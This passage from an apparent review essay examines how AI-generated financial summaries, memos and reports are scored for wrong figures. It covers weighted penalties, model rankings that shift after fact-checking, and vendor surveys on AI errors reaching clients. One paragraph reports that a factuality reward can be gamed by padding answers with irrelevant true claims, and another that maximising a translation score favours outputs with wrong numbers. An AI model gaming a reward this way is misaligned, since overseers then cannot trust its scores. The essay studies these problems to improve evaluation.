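| Weakens an important fact or comparison | 12 | None | 80 |
| Reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation | 25 | 60 | 60 |

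If several false claims have the same cause, the answer loses points only once. The size of the deduction for a wrong figure can also depend on what the answer is about. An answer that gives Apple's operating expenses as $57,467 million might lose 3 points if it is about Apple's products and 25 if it is about whether Apple's spending had risen.

Financial experts compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On pairs where checking the facts had changed which answer ranked higher, the weighted score agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A flat penalty of 8 points per false claim agreed 55% of the time, and the original score, without fact-checking, agreed 20% of the time. On randomly chosen pairs, the weighted score did only slightly better than the flat penalty, at 73% against 71%. Weighting therefore seems to help mainly in close or disputed cases. The penalties cover false claims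 of every kind, so the results don't show how well they work for figures alone.

*CRIMSON* (2026) does something similar for AI-written radiology reports. Its designers worked with chest and heart radiologists to sort findings into urgent, actionable but not urgent, not actionable, and expected or harmless. The weight of an error also varies with the patient, so failing to mention hardened arteries can matter more or less depending on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. This is close to the SEC staff's view that whether an error is material depends on the circumstances.

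The weak point in weighting claims by importance is choosing the weights. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that existing factuality scores barely change when the key information is wrong, and it proposes scores that are more sensitive to such errors. But the improvement was moderate, and the paper acknowledges that it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

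A grading scale that weights errors poorly can produce strange results. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) grades Chinese financial answers from 0 to 5. An answer with one rounding slip gets a 4, and one that writes "ten thousand yuan" instead of "hundred million yuan" gets a 3. The second answer is off by a factor of 10,000, but that error lowers the grade by only one more point than the rounding slip. An answer that attributes one company's figures to another gets a 1, which seems more reasonable.

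A different approach is to measure the consequence directly. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) has a language model make an investment decision from a summary of a company's disclosure, then checks whether that decision differs from the one the full text implies. One way of summarising earnings calls changed 20.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions. Wrong figures may not explain all of these changes, because omissions or changes of tone can also alter a decision. A developer could test a single figure by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes, though the result would depend on how closely the model's decisions resemble an investor's.

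### When a weak score makes the decision

A score that overlooks wrong figures does harm mainly when someone acts on it, and developers use scores to choose between models, train them and decide whether a document is ready.

Two studies have demonstrated the first risk, which is choosing the worse model. In the basketball experiment by Wiseman and colleagues, a neural system got a higher BLEU score than a template system that got far more facts right. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a similar result, in which a system that copied sentences got a higher ROUGE score than one that was better on the facts. That test used only three articles about one company, and the main author alone judged the accuracy.

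In *AgenticFinBench*, a more recent and much larger study, Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness ranked first before they checked the facts. After the check, it lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first.

| Rank after fact-checking | Model and harness | Score | Answers with an invented false claim |
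|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 89.2 | 3.0% |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 87.8 | 41.7% |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 87.3 | 0.9% |

The last column counts false claims that had no support in the material the system retrieved. The difference in scores between first and fourth place could be due to chance, but the difference in the last column is too large for that. Even the corrected score ranks DeepSeek above GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra made such claims in far fewer answers. A company choosing a model to write earnings summaries should probably look at the last column before the score.

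Rankings of AI systems can also depend on whether one measures errors by claim or by document. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* compared 1,440 memos with the company documents behind them. Of the four systems, Codex, using GPT-5.5, had the highest share of contradicted claims (1.77%) but the lowest share of memos containing at least one such claim (36.9%). Nearly a third of its contradicted claims were false statements that the company had not disclosed something. Without those, its share of contradicted claims would be 1.19%, in line with the other systems.

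There is partial evidence for the second risk, training a model towards a score that ignores numbers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined methods that reward a model for factual answers. One of them, FactGRPO, gives a true but irrelevant claim the same reward as a relevant one, so a model can raise its score by adding filler. Other rewards favoured short answers or a particular format, and the rewards were inconsistent with each other and with the benchmarks. The study shows that training on a factuality score can teach a model the wrong behaviour, but it did not look at numbers separately.

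The closest evidence on numbers comes from Amrhein and Sennrich, whose system picked translations with wrong numbers when it searched for the highest COMET score. They changed how the system chose its output rather than how it learned, but training a model to score well on COMET would push it toward the same errors.

Li and Liu provide weaker, indirect evidence. They fine-tuned their models, which teaches them to imitate sample texts rather than to improve a score. When the source contained no amounts of money, the fine-tuned models invented amounts in 90% to 100% of summaries, compared with 0.8% for the original model. The kind of training text mattered more than the quantity. With 3,500 examples of financial style alone, the overall rate of invented amounts was 64.6%, and with a mixture of style, questions and calculations it was 90.8%. The 64.6% figure is probably too low, because that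 model sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space.

The third risk, releasing a document because it scored well, is supported mostly by argument. Payzun and colleagues warn that an average score can hide rare but severe failures, and want banks to check the worst cases and the results for each category before approving a system. They also want banks to repeat their tests when they replace a model, because a newer model can score higher yet behave differently in important ways.

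An average error rate could mislead an editor about how many memos contain errors. Between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims in the memos contradicted the company's documents, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one such claim. Codex made about 63 claims per memo, so about 68% of its memos would have contained an error if its errors were independent. Only 37% did, because its errors clustered. Affected Codex memos had three errors on average, and 25 of the 360 memos had six or more.

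These results show that a low error rate is a poor reason to release a memo unread, but not that readers would have lost money. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* treats a contradicted claim as a reason to check the memo, "not a materiality score", and some of the errors may have been trivial.

### What companies say about missed errors

Two 2026 surveys suggest that reviewers often miss AI errors. Both surveys come from companies that sell software to finance teams, and the figure from each has changed meaning as others repeated it.

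Workiva, which sells reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, for *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Of the executives, 26% said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. That is about 220 people if "executives" means the 847. Yet 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed.

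A board is part of the company, so some of these errors may never have reached investors. The figure also measures how many executives knew of an error, so it is a poor guide to how common errors are. A company that doesn't audit its use of AI would have nothing to report, and two executives could be describing the same incident.

In a Workiva survey conducted in May, 47% of investors said they actively looked for AI errors in company disclosures, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. In *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, Lagonsin (2026) wrote that audits had caught the mistakes "before they reached" outside audiences or boards. The 26% figure in that sentence is correct, but it refers to errors that did get out. A program that checked only the number would not have caught this misstatement.

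The second survey comes from Macabacus, which sells software for building financial models and presentations. Macabacus (2026) announced that 62% of financial services professionals said an AI-generated error had reached a client. According to the fuller account in Randall (2026), 62% believed that an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The article's headline, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, overstates the finding even more than the announcement does, because the survey counted people, not firms.

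Many of those people were guessing. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". That would be about 29% of all respondents, leaving 33% who were more certain. But the 46% may be a share of all respondents, in which case only 16% were more certain. Macabacus surveyed its own users, who number 75,000, and Randall doesn't say how many replied. People who use AI heavily or have had trouble with it may have been more likely to answer.

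Both percentages refer to "AI errors", which can include false statements, bad sources and formatting mistakes as well as wrong figures. The AI-related problems in reports by Deloitte and KPMG, the best-known failures at large professional firms, were mainly invented citations, which a check of the numbers would not have found. Bing's summary of Gap's results is a better example of the risk with figures.

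The surveys also don't measure the cost of a missed error, but a rough calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Suppose that 40 of every 100 memos contain one error, as the results for investment memos roughly suggest, and that a reader finds 60% of errors, the average in Panko's review of spreadsheet experiments. Checking 100 memos for half an hour each would take 50 hours and find 24 errors, or about two hours per error. This is worthwhile if the average missed error would cost more to put right than two hours of checking. A false profit figure sent to investors almost certainly would, though a wrong date in a background paragraph might not.
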